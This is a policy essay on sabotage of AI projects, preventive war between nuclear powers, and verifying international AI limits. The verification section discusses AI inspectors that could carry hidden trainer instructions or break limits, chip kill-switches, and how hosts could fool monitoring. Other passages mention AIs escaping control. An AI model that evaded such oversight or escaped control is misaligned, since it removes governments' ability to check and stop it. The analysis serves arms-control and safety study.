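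Most customers recovered much sooner. After the first strike, AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move their work to other regions, and most did so before the second zone failed, according to *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. Most UAE customers also resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware also reports that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site, which the Reuters and Help Net Security accounts do not mention.

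The attacks did not end the Gulf's AI boom. Analysts interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) said in October that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects had generally continued, although insurance had become much more expensive and some boards were wary of investing more. Yasir Atalan, a researcher at CSIS, likewise expected companies to delay and diversify their projects rather than abandon them. Atalan reports in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that Indian data-centre companies received enquiries about up to 500 megawatts of capacity within a couple of weeks.

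The builders have started to adapt. The UAE had planned to put five gigawatts of AI data centres on a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Unnamed sources told Reuters that it will now probably spread most of them around the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and some underground buildings. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned.

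Oracle, which is adding data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, has become more secretive. One of its executives said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the company was reluctant to say where they all were, in case "bad actors" found out. Secrecy may not work for the largest sites. In April, Iran's armed forces published a map purporting to show the first phase of the UAE campus, at a location that was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location to Reuters.

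### How far does the Gulf case apply to AI training?

The attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can disable a large data centre for months, and that backups elsewhere can save the data. It is less clear how long a similar attack would delay the training of an advanced AI model, because the AWS sites provided ordinary cloud services.

A developer might recover faster than AWS did. Banks benefit from a nearby data centre because their customers need quick answers, but Brookings notes that training depends much less on location, so a developer with enough chips on another continent could continue there. AWS also had little reason to hurry its repairs in a war zone, but a government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence would spend whatever it took to rebuild.

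But a sabotaged project could have serious trouble finding enough chips. A bank needs only a small part of a data centre, which it can rent from many companies. A project that trained its models on one enormous campus might find no other site large enough. Its work could stop until it built another or persuaded other owners to give up theirs.

The Gulf case also gives little guidance on whether anyone would attack an American or Chinese training site. Iran was already at war and was trying to punish the United States and its partners, not to stop an AI project. Most American and Chinese data centres are on home soil. According to the essay in the Modern War Institute's journal, this protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

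### Two months in every six

Abecassis's tabletop exercises, in which people play governments in an imagined crisis, offer some evidence about sabotage between great powers. When he wrote his critique for MIRI in April 2025, he had watched two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, and had never seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt an AI project.

He calls this a limited sample. It is also weak evidence about the effects of an attack, because the players can't really break into a data centre and somebody has to decide how much damage each attack does. The exercises are better evidence of how people respond to sabotage, and these players mostly kept going.

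Sabotage can slow a project without stopping it. Suppose a project needs 24 months of uninterrupted work but loses two months in every six to sabotage. It makes four months of progress each half-year, so it takes six half-years, or 36 months, to finish.

| Months lost in every six | Months needed to finish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24 |
| 1 | 29 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 48 |
| 4 | 72 |
| 5 | 144 |

Sabotage would have to be extremely effective to come close to halting this project. To stretch it to five years, rivals would have to set it back 3.6 months in every six, and keep doing so while its owners learned from each attack.

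Sabotage also leaves the order unchanged if it slows both projects at the same rate. A rival that would have needed 30 months finishes after 45, and the leader's advantage grows from six months to nine because both projects are moving more slowly.

Sabotage changes who finishes first only if one side loses much more time than the other. If the leader loses three months in every six and its rival loses only one, the leader needs 48 months to finish and the rival needs 36. That could happen to the United States, whose AI companies have poor security. Washington would then have a strong reason to attack the Chinese project harder.

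A short delay sets the leader back further during an intelligence recursion. If the leader is working at ten times the normal pace, it loses 20 months of ordinary progress in a two-month outage. But a rival six months behind would need the outage to last six months to catch up. Some outages in the Gulf lasted that long, though a project with several sites would not have been idle the whole time.

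### Is delay enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival, because it also sends a warning and makes the rival spend money on protection.

The value of delay depends on what a state fears. If it fears that somebody will lose control of AI, it gains from slowing everyone down, provided that researchers or diplomats make good use of the extra time. If it fears domination by the leader, a delay that affects both sides equally helps it little, because it would have another year to prepare but would still reach superintelligence after the leader.

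Sabotage meant as a warning risks revealing the attacker's hidden way into a project, which the victim will then try to close. A state might therefore be able to send only a few warnings before it ran out of ways in. It would also have to choose between using its best method early, as a warning, and saving it for when it needed to do real damage.

The strongest part of the reply is probably that protection itself slows a project. Suppose a project with 24 months of work spends a fifth of its chips and staff on security. The work now takes 30 months, even if nobody attacks. Without protection, sabotage that wiped out two months in every six would stretch the project to 36 months. If security cuts that loss to half a month in every six, the project finishes in about 33 months. Threatening this project would therefore make it slower, but also harder to sabotage. If security took up 30 per cent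 of its resources, the project would need about 37 months, and it would finish sooner without the protection.

The Gulf attacks make fortifying a data centre a less reliable sign of hostility. The UAE is considering burying data centres to protect them from Iranian drones and missiles, and EnterpriseAM lists cheaper precautions such as nets, jammers and a stock of spare parts. As more owners take such precautions for ordinary reasons, states will find it harder to tell prudence from a bid for dominance, and harder to agree on a rule against fortifying AI projects.

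Sam Winter-Levy, who opposed building American AI data centres in the Middle East even before the war, told EnterpriseAM that hardening them was possible but expensive, and made the economics of building there more uncertain. A company might decide the price was too high, but a government that feared for its survival would be less likely to.

### If AI strengthens cyber defence

AI that can find flaws in software could help intruders exploit them or help owners fix them. It is hard to predict which side will gain more. Owners can inspect and change their systems, but an intruder needs only one flaw that the owners have missed.

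This is a particular problem for MAIM because the threat matters most against the project that is furthest ahead. That project may also have the best AI to defend itself, so a lagging state would be trying to break in with weaker tools. If better defences cut the time the leader loses to sabotage from two months to half a month in every six, its 24-month project would take only about 26 months.

The lagging state could try to break into the leader's systems before the leader pulled ahead, but it would then have to keep its access hidden while the leader used AI to search for it. Sabotage through disloyal employees or tampered components might still work if the leader's software became more secure, although AI could help to find those too.

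If attackers gained more than defenders, sabotage would be a more effective threat but harder to control. Weaker states and criminal groups might also be able to damage AI projects, and the victims might not know whom to blame. A small group that did not care about limiting escalation could ruin a project that the major powers had agreed to leave alone.

Strong cyber defence would leave missiles and drones as the main way to disable a project, since better software cannot protect buildings and cooling towers from them. A physical attack could succeed without destroying every site, because a surviving data centre may only keep the project going slowly. A disarming nuclear strike has no such margin, since a single surviving submarine can destroy cities. If an attack destroyed eight of an AI project's ten equal sites, six months of remaining work would take 30 months. That two-year delay is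 more than enough to reverse the present gap between the United States and China.

The attack would have to come before the project finished its most important model. After that, the owner could run copies on whatever chips survived, and might not need many.

If cyberattacks stopped working, states would lose most of the milder options that were supposed to make their threat of sabotage believable. The threat would then depend on a government being willing to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country.

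## Would fear of a rival's lead cause a preventive strike?

A government can fear a rival's lead without attacking the rival. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller separates two steps from an AI race to a war. AI has to give some leader a reason to use force, and that leader then has to decide that force is worth the risk. Mueller thinks discussions of AI and war often concentrate on the first step. He notes that states have always had plenty of enemies, but wars between states are rare, particularly in the past 80 years.

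### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two states that agree about who would win can usually do better by dividing what they are disputing. If one has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a split of roughly 80 to 20 spares both the losses of fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. Each may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

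Suppose the United States were about to gain a decisive advantage in AI and promised China a fair share of the benefits forever. China might accept if it could be sure the United States would keep its promise. But once the United States was strong enough, it could break its word, and no court or world government could stop it. Even a sincere American president might be unable to bind a successor. The danger of a preventive strike comes from this inability to commit rather than from the growth in power itself, because the two states would have no need to fight if they could enforce the promise.

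Compromise over AI is especially difficult because computing power is a source of future strength. A state that gives up some of it to keep the peace is less able to resist the next demand.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war. A simple model can help show how the size of that risk depends on the numbers. In it, a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war would keep all of it from then on.

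- *p*₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, and *p*₂ is its chance later.
- *c* is the cost of war to the declining state, spread evenly over all periods.
- *d* is the weight the declining state gives to everything after the present period.

A war now is worth 1 − *p*₁ − *c* per period to the declining state. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole stake in the present period. Later, it can hold out only for what it would get by fighting then, or for nothing if fighting would leave it worse off than that. It therefore strikes if

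1 − *p*₁ − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, 1 − *p*₂ − *c*).

This simplifies Fearon's model, in which states bear the cost of war once instead of spreading it out. In the following cases, *d* is 0.9 and *p*₁ is 0.5, so the two states start out equally strong.

| Rising state's later chance of winning (*p*₂) | Cost of war (*c*) | Value of striking | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
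| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Strike |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.235 | Wait |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Wait |

A small shift in power does not cause a war, because the declining state can still expect a tolerable share later. A large shift does, unless war would be too destructive. In that case the state waits, even though it expects to lose everything after the present period.

A nuclear war would be a far greater loss than 0.45. Suppose the state in the first case values one at −5. It then prefers to wait if it thinks a strike has more than about a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war can therefore deter even a government that expects a rival to surpass it.

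This result depends on two assumptions that might not hold for AI. The first is about how soon the shift comes. If it comes so soon that the present period is only a fiftieth of what matters to the state, *d* is 0.98 and waiting is worth 0.02, so the state in the third case strikes.

The second is that the worst possible peace is worth 0. A government that expected permanent subjection, or expected a rival's AI to kill its people, might value that future at −1. Waiting would then be worth −0.8, and the state in the first case would accept up to a 19 per cent chance of nuclear war rather than wait. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly argues that mutual assured destruction no longer deters governments if they see the loss of sovereignty as worse than nuclear war.

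### What a nuclear power could still keep

In a later chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives a reason to doubt this bleak version. In the auction described earlier, a nuclear power that had fallen behind in AI could still protect its vital interests by outbidding its rival. In the first case in the table, the declining state would no longer strike if its own weapons let it keep a fifth of the stake later, because waiting would then be worth 0.28. Keeping a little over a tenth would be enough to make it wait.

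The nuclear weapons of both states discourage a preventive strike, because the rising state's weapons make it more dangerous to attack and the declining state's own weapons make it less afraid to wait.

Fearon also objects to assuming that AGI could have any power the laws of physics allow. If that were true, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He concludes that the chance of decisive new weapons is too small to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks. This conclusion follows if he is right about the technology, but that is uncertain for the reasons given earlier about how large a shift in power could be.

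He does see a danger in a crisis. If two states were already close to war, each might fear that the other was about to strike, and any new temptation to strike first would make that fear worse. But he thinks even a leader who believed they had a better chance of disarming an enemy would probably not plan a nuclear attack in advance.

Mueller gives more weight to what leaders believe about AGI than to how fast the technology is advancing. Frelinger, his co-author on Rideout, says in the podcast RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026) that "self-induced fears" about AGI could make governments behave unpredictably.

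*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper concludes that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter notes that people who advise governments therefore face a difficult choice between warning leaders about what powerful AI might do, which could make an attack more likely, and staying quiet, which could leave leaders unprepared.

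### When governments considered striking first

Governments have faced comparable decisions about nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, some American officials wanted to go to war before it had many more. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether the United States had a duty to fight at a moment it chose. But by early 1955 his government's official policy rejected preventive war.

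American leaders next worried about China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike that September, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

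Israel did carry out a preventive strike on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did little in reply. It then began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one.

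The attacks on Iran had wider consequences. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists. American bombers joined the attack on 22 June, hitting targets including the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years. Eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and Iranian drones hit the Gulf data centres.

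| Target | Outcome | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No attack | No, but its army threatened western Europe |
| Soviet Union, 1949–55 | No attack | Yes, more easily against American allies than the United States |
| China, 1963–64 | No attack | No, though it had a nuclear-armed ally on bad terms with it |
| Iraq, 1981 | Attack | No |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Attack | No |

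These cases fit the model fairly well. Johnson's advisers expected a small shift in power, as in the model's second case, while Israel expected a large one and could strike with little loss, as in the first. The Soviet Union in the 1950s looks more like the third. But it is easy to choose numbers that fit once the outcome is known, and governments had other reasons for their decisions. Many Americans, for example, thought a surprise attack on the Soviet Union would be wrong.

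The attacks on Iraq and Iran are weak evidence about an attack on a Chinese or American AI project, mainly because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A closer case occurred in 1969, when a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, following border clashes between the Soviet Union and China. China had a few nuclear weapons by then, although it could not deliver them reliably, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

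Mueller's example of Japan in 1941 suggests, however, that such fear could cause a strike. Japan's leaders attacked a much stronger United States because they thought the alternative was strategic ruin, and Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly. Japan's choice shows that a government can start a war it will probably lose when it thinks peace will be worse. But Japan did not face nuclear retaliation, so the example doesn't show that China would accept that risk.

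Leaders may also miscalculate. Mueller attributes most major wars largely to poor decisions by clever, reasonably well-informed leaders. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* accuses American foreign-policy elites of "rational actorism", a naive faith that people behave rationally. Fearon's theory assumes rational leaders, so it identifies only some of the ways a war could start.

### What players do in games

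Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about an AI race, typically with four teams representing governments and companies such as those of the United States and China. Its developers reported that teams playing governments sometimes used military force when they thought they were falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They also said that this concern had been rising over time.

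RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study more directly when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). The researchers also ask how beliefs about the speed and direction of AI development affect players' willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents what it learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. So far, the game is more useful for working out what to test than for estimating how likely an attack is.

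Players in all such games face no real danger, so they may take nuclear war much less seriously than a real president would. They might then order strikes where real leaders would hold back. But players also usually have little to lose if their country falls behind, which could make them more relaxed about a rival's lead than a frightened government would be.

### After a limited attack

The model treats an attack as an all-or-nothing war, but a government could choose something smaller. In the third case, war is worth 0.05 to the state and waiting is worth 0.10. If the state could secretly delay its rival's project by one period at a loss of 0.05, it would get two good periods instead of one, worth 0.19 before subtracting the loss and 0.14 after. That is more than waiting is worth, so sabotage would appeal to this state even though it would not choose war.

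If the state again values nuclear war at −5, it prefers to wait once the risk that sabotage escalates to nuclear war exceeds about 0.8 per cent. Nobody could estimate such a small risk with any confidence, so an optimistic adviser and a pessimistic one could easily give a president opposite advice.

Mueller also argues that defences that lower an attack's chance of success deter an attacker only if the attack costs something. Bombing raids are expensive, but a cyberattack can be so cheap that a government might try one with little hope of success. He thinks some attacks must be limited or ambiguous enough to carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, although neither side would know in advance exactly where that threshold lies.

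American policy leaves that level unclear. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allowed for nuclear use after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure. The Biden administration dropped this wording in its 2022 review, but still wanted nuclear weapons to deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences. Destroying one data centre would probably not qualify under either policy, but a campaign that crippled most of the American AI industry might.

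Nuclear powers have put up with serious attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The two countries were already at war, though, and Ukraine posed no threat to Russia's survival. Russia might react differently if it thought an attack was the first move in a bid for permanent dominance.

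The more realistic danger is a series of retaliations. China might answer the loss of a data centre by disabling an American one. The United States might then strike the base that attack came from, and the two countries' armed forces would be fighting. Suppose each of those two retaliations, and a third step to nuclear use, had a one in five chance of following the step before. The chance of nuclear war would then be 0.8 per cent, which is the level of risk at which the state in the example gives up on sabotage.

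Drawing on an exercise called Azure Dragon, Keay and Peters (2026) report in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* that a major conventional war over Taiwan could lead to limited nuclear war. The Heritage Foundation, which published their paper, uses the exercise to argue for more American nuclear weapons in the region, so it had a reason to emphasise the danger. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a dispute about AI is likely to become part of the older dispute over the island. Mueller notes that the United States or China might also attack the other's AI industry during a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI.

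Slow attribution makes retaliation harder to control. Predd and colleagues ran seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China stirred up American anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible, or to agree on a response, soon enough to be useful.

### Russia and other weaker nuclear states

Russia cannot compete with the United States or China in AI, so IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack. Russia's very large nuclear arsenal is its main claim to be their equal, so it would lose a great deal if AI made those weapons vulnerable.

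Russia's position also gives it reasons to hold back. Destroying American data centres would not put Russia in the lead and might give China the lead. To stop superintelligence altogether, Russia would have to disable projects in both countries and keep them disabled. If it had an even chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping both would be only one in four, and the attempt would make enemies of the two strongest states in the world.

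Russia is more likely to threaten nuclear war. Its doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The doctrine also covers attacks on infrastructure that would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate, which might include an AI-assisted cyberattack on its command systems. Such threats could protect Russia from coercion without requiring it to stop a rival's AI project.

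North Korea and Pakistan have smaller arsenals, which would probably be easier to find and destroy, so they would have good reason to fear an AI-enabled rival. But they would have little ability to damage data centres thousands of kilometres away. They would be more likely to take the risky protective measures described earlier, such as building more weapons or loosening control over their use.

### Does Beijing expect a decisive AGI?

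Chinese leaders will not attack to prevent defeat unless they expect to be defeated. Mueller suggests that they might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and then using it better. Stealing American research would be a priority under this strategy, and an attack would destroy the research they hoped to copy. He adds that they might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private company.

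Official policy is consistent with this view. China's AI+ initiative of August 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, not for reaching AGI. Stokes and Mazarr both find that Chinese leaders have not made AGI their overriding concern. In the model's terms, these leaders seem to expect a *p*₂ nearer to 0.55 than to 0.95.

Some Chinese industry leaders think differently. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's goal, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the starting point on the way to superintelligence. Company leaders have commercial reasons to talk this way, as they do in America. But if China's top leaders came to share this view, or if a dramatic American success seemed to confirm it, China's incentive to attack could grow quickly.

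Stokes's report for CNAS and the RAND exercises on a simulated breakthrough suggest that American beliefs matter just as much. Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might also attack others to preserve its advantage. A preventive strike could therefore come from the leading state, which might want to use its large military advantage before it faded.

### Aggression or self-defence?

Supporters and critics of MAIM describe the same attack in opposite ways. Hendrycks and colleagues call a bid for AI dominance "aggressive" and sabotage in response to it "preventive". Mazarr describes their proposal as a world of threatened preventive war.

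International law mostly supports the critics, at least on physical attacks. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act when an attack is imminent, but few accept a war to stop a more distant danger. Mueller likewise notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Training an AI model is even further from an armed attack than building a reactor that might supply plutonium.

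Supporters can reply that these rules suit weapons that leave their victims time to respond. If a rival's superintelligence would make defence impossible, a state that waited until an attack was imminent would be too late to defend itself. Its last chance might come while the rival was still only running experiments. This is a serious argument, and it holds even if the rival has no hostile plans, because an AI that escaped control could be just as dangerous.

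But almost any state that was falling behind could make the same argument. China could use it to justify striking American chip factories, or the United States to justify striking Chinese ones, and each would have to rely on its own forecast of what the other would do with the resulting AI. If that forecast was wrong, the strike would be an unprovoked attack rather than self-defence. A government that thinks it has suffered an unprovoked attack will also find it politically harder not to retaliate.

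Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a threat of force by a coalition of states against someone who has violated well-defined safety and security standards. If the coalition carried out its threat, the attack might look the same as a pre-emptive strike, but the target would have known the rule before breaking it, and more than one frightened government would have judged that it had done so. The distinction works only if states can agree on the standards beforehand and detect violations.

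## Can limits be verified, and would Washington and Beijing accept them?

Any agreed limit on AI, from a ban on intelligence recursion to an early cap on compute, needs a way for each side to check that the other is keeping it. Satellites and spies can find large data centres but can rarely show what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors working with the host's consent could learn much more. They would want to know where the chips are, how many are linked together, what they are computing, and whether the host has any it hasn't declared.

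*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually become confident about all of this for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The working paper, which RAND released before formal peer review, draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. It also says that many of the technologies don't exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

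### Where are the chips?

A chip's response time can help to prove its location. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key inside the chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds over fibre puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Servers in several cities could narrow the area.

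The host can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is, but can't make the signal travel faster. To cheat, it would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device near the server. The real chip could then be anywhere. The method therefore depends on the chip's resistance to tampering. Baker and colleagues note that some of the necessary security features are already common because they protect owners from hackers. But they warn of severe security problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust, and think owners may have to replace insecure chips. Beijing would have obvious reasons to doubt a key inside an American chip, as Washington would with a Huawei chip.

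According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an advantage of this method is that nobody has to enter the data centre and the chip may reveal only its general location. That would matter to a government that feared sabotage.

### How many are linked?

The same paper argues that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. The host would declare its data centres, and inspectors would visit, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. They would then install cameras to check that the declared chips stayed there. A tamper-evident case would show whether anyone had opened a camera, and a digital signature on each image would make it hard to substitute old footage. The obvious ways to cheat are to leave some chips undeclared or to replace real ones with dummies before a recount.

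Counting chips isn't enough, because 10,000 unconnected chips can't train a large model together. Inspectors would also trace the cables and might limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each taking up two bytes. Exchanging a full update between two groups of chips would take about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second, and 16 seconds over a connection a hundred times faster. If the groups have to exchange updates after every few seconds of work, the slow connection makes training impractical.

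Developers can get around this by letting each group work alone for longer between updates. Exchanging updates every 500 training steps instead of every step cuts the data sent by a factor of 500. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a state breaking a ban on large training runs would do something like this, covertly spreading the work over many places.

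### What are they computing?

A developer could keep a signed record of its training work, which inspectors would check like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, together with the data and code it has used since the last copy.
2. It computes a short digital fingerprint of each copy, signs it and gives it to the inspectors straight away. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, but it will no longer match if the developer alters the copy later.
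3. The inspectors choose some stretches of the training at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the work and checks that it arrives at the next copy.
5. The inspectors add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done, which they estimate from measurements such as power use.

Random checks can take fairly little work. If 2 per cent of the stretches are false and the inspectors repeat 100 stretches chosen at random, they have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch.

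The last step is meant to catch a secret job running alongside the declared one. If the inspectors' estimate for a site with 100,000 chips could be wrong by 5 per cent, the host could hide a job that used 5,000 of them. The fourth step also has a weakness, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Inspectors therefore have to accept near matches, and a cheat can exploit the tolerance. Baker and colleagues say that detecting data and code designed to fool such a check is an unsolved problem. They suggest a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, which is encouraging, but a government's best hackers have not yet tried to defeat those answers.

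Training records would also show only part of an intelligence recursion, because the AIs doing the research would be running rather than being trained. To inspectors, their work might look much like that of AIs writing ordinary software. Inspectors would also need to examine the code and results, the things a company most wants to keep secret.

### Are there undeclared sites?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first on chips that a state already had when it signed and chose not to declare. Epoch AI located the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Declared and new chips are easier to verify. If all the declared chips are in monitored buildings, inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. They can also track new chips from the factory, because TSMC makes almost all of the advanced ones and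 ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits.

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections. These allow a state that suspects a secret site, perhaps because of a satellite image or an informant, to demand a visit, and the host has to admit inspectors within an agreed time. The host might use that time to move the evidence. Ten lorries, each carrying a shipping container of 100 chips, could remove 1,000 H100s overnight. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of cheating.

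Informants are more likely to expose a large conspiracy than a small one. If each person in a secret project had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any year, a project with 500 people would have about a 78 per cent chance of being exposed within three years, compared with about 14 per cent for a project with 50 people. AI that replaced most of the researchers would therefore make a secret project less likely to be exposed.

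The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union joined the treaty that banned such weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments learned the programme's scale only when defectors described it many years later.

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six layers of verification.

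| Layer | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Could give the most detailed view of their work | Unsolved security problems |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Could fit some existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Could fit existing chips | The analysis is unproven and needs trusted computers |
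| Whistleblower programmes | Close to ready | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation, and all six were independent, a violator would escape detection only one time in 64. But a secret site with a small, loyal staff could defeat several layers at once, so the real chance would be higher. Only the three layers that rely on people could offer much assurance soon.

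### AI inspectors and shared off-switches

Two governments might create the kind of AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for by agreeing on a single AI model and both examining its files. A sealed computer inside the data centre would run the model on code and records that the host would never show to foreigners. The model would answer an agreed list of yes-or-no questions, and the computer would then erase everything except the answers.

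An inspector like this could leak very little information. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, whereas the files of the trillion-parameter model described earlier contain 16 trillion bits. A rival couldn't steal the model this way, but a single answer could still reveal something important, such as whether the host's AI can find a submarine. The governments would therefore have to choose the questions carefully.

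Nobody has shown that such an inspector would be trustworthy. There is no reliable way to prove that a large AI model has no hidden instructions from the people who trained it. The host could plant misleading text in its records, or leave some of them out. An inspector much less capable than the AI it was examining might miss a violation, while a more capable one might itself break the limit.

Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include some kind of kill-switch. In one possible design for a joint switch, each chip works only while it has a current digital licence, and both governments have to sign every renewal. If either refuses, the chips stop when the licence runs out. The host can't prevent this by disconnecting the chips, because they don't need a signal to stop.

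With weekly licences, a project could continue for up to seven days after a refusal. A recursion running at ten times the normal pace would make ten weeks of ordinary progress in that time. Daily licences would shorten the delay, but then a brief technical fault or diplomatic quarrel could shut down hospitals and businesses that use the same chips.

It is also hard to decide who should control the switch. A government that can stop the chips alone can use this power in a trade dispute, but if both governments have to agree, a violator can refuse. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement through verification technology. This guards against abuse, but it helps against a violator only if the violator can't veto the decision. A hacker who stole the signing keys might also be able to disable a country's AI industry. Cutting the power to a whole site is technically simpler,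 but it requires the host's guards to stand aside.

### When inspection gives away secrets

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors need deep access to tell them apart. But AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so that access would expose much that is unrelated to the agreement.

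They contrast this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but its range of uses is narrow and it is housed in separate facilities. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's conventional forces. An inspector who examined an advanced AI model might learn its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

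Inspectors would also see the cooling plant, the power supply and the guards. If a state expects sabotage, it may worry that an inspection to prove it is keeping to the limits could also help a rival plan an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues might accept this exposure, since they want AI projects to stay vulnerable, but it would undermine Mazarr's plan to hide and harden them.

Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion that the security risks of transparency "inevitably outweigh" the benefits of restraint seems too strong. The benefits depend on how dangerous governments think the race is, and the risks depend on how much an inspection reveals. Sealed devices that reported only whether a site was complying would reduce those risks considerably. But nobody has yet built a set of such devices that both governments trust, so Vaynman and Volpe describe the present choice fairly well.

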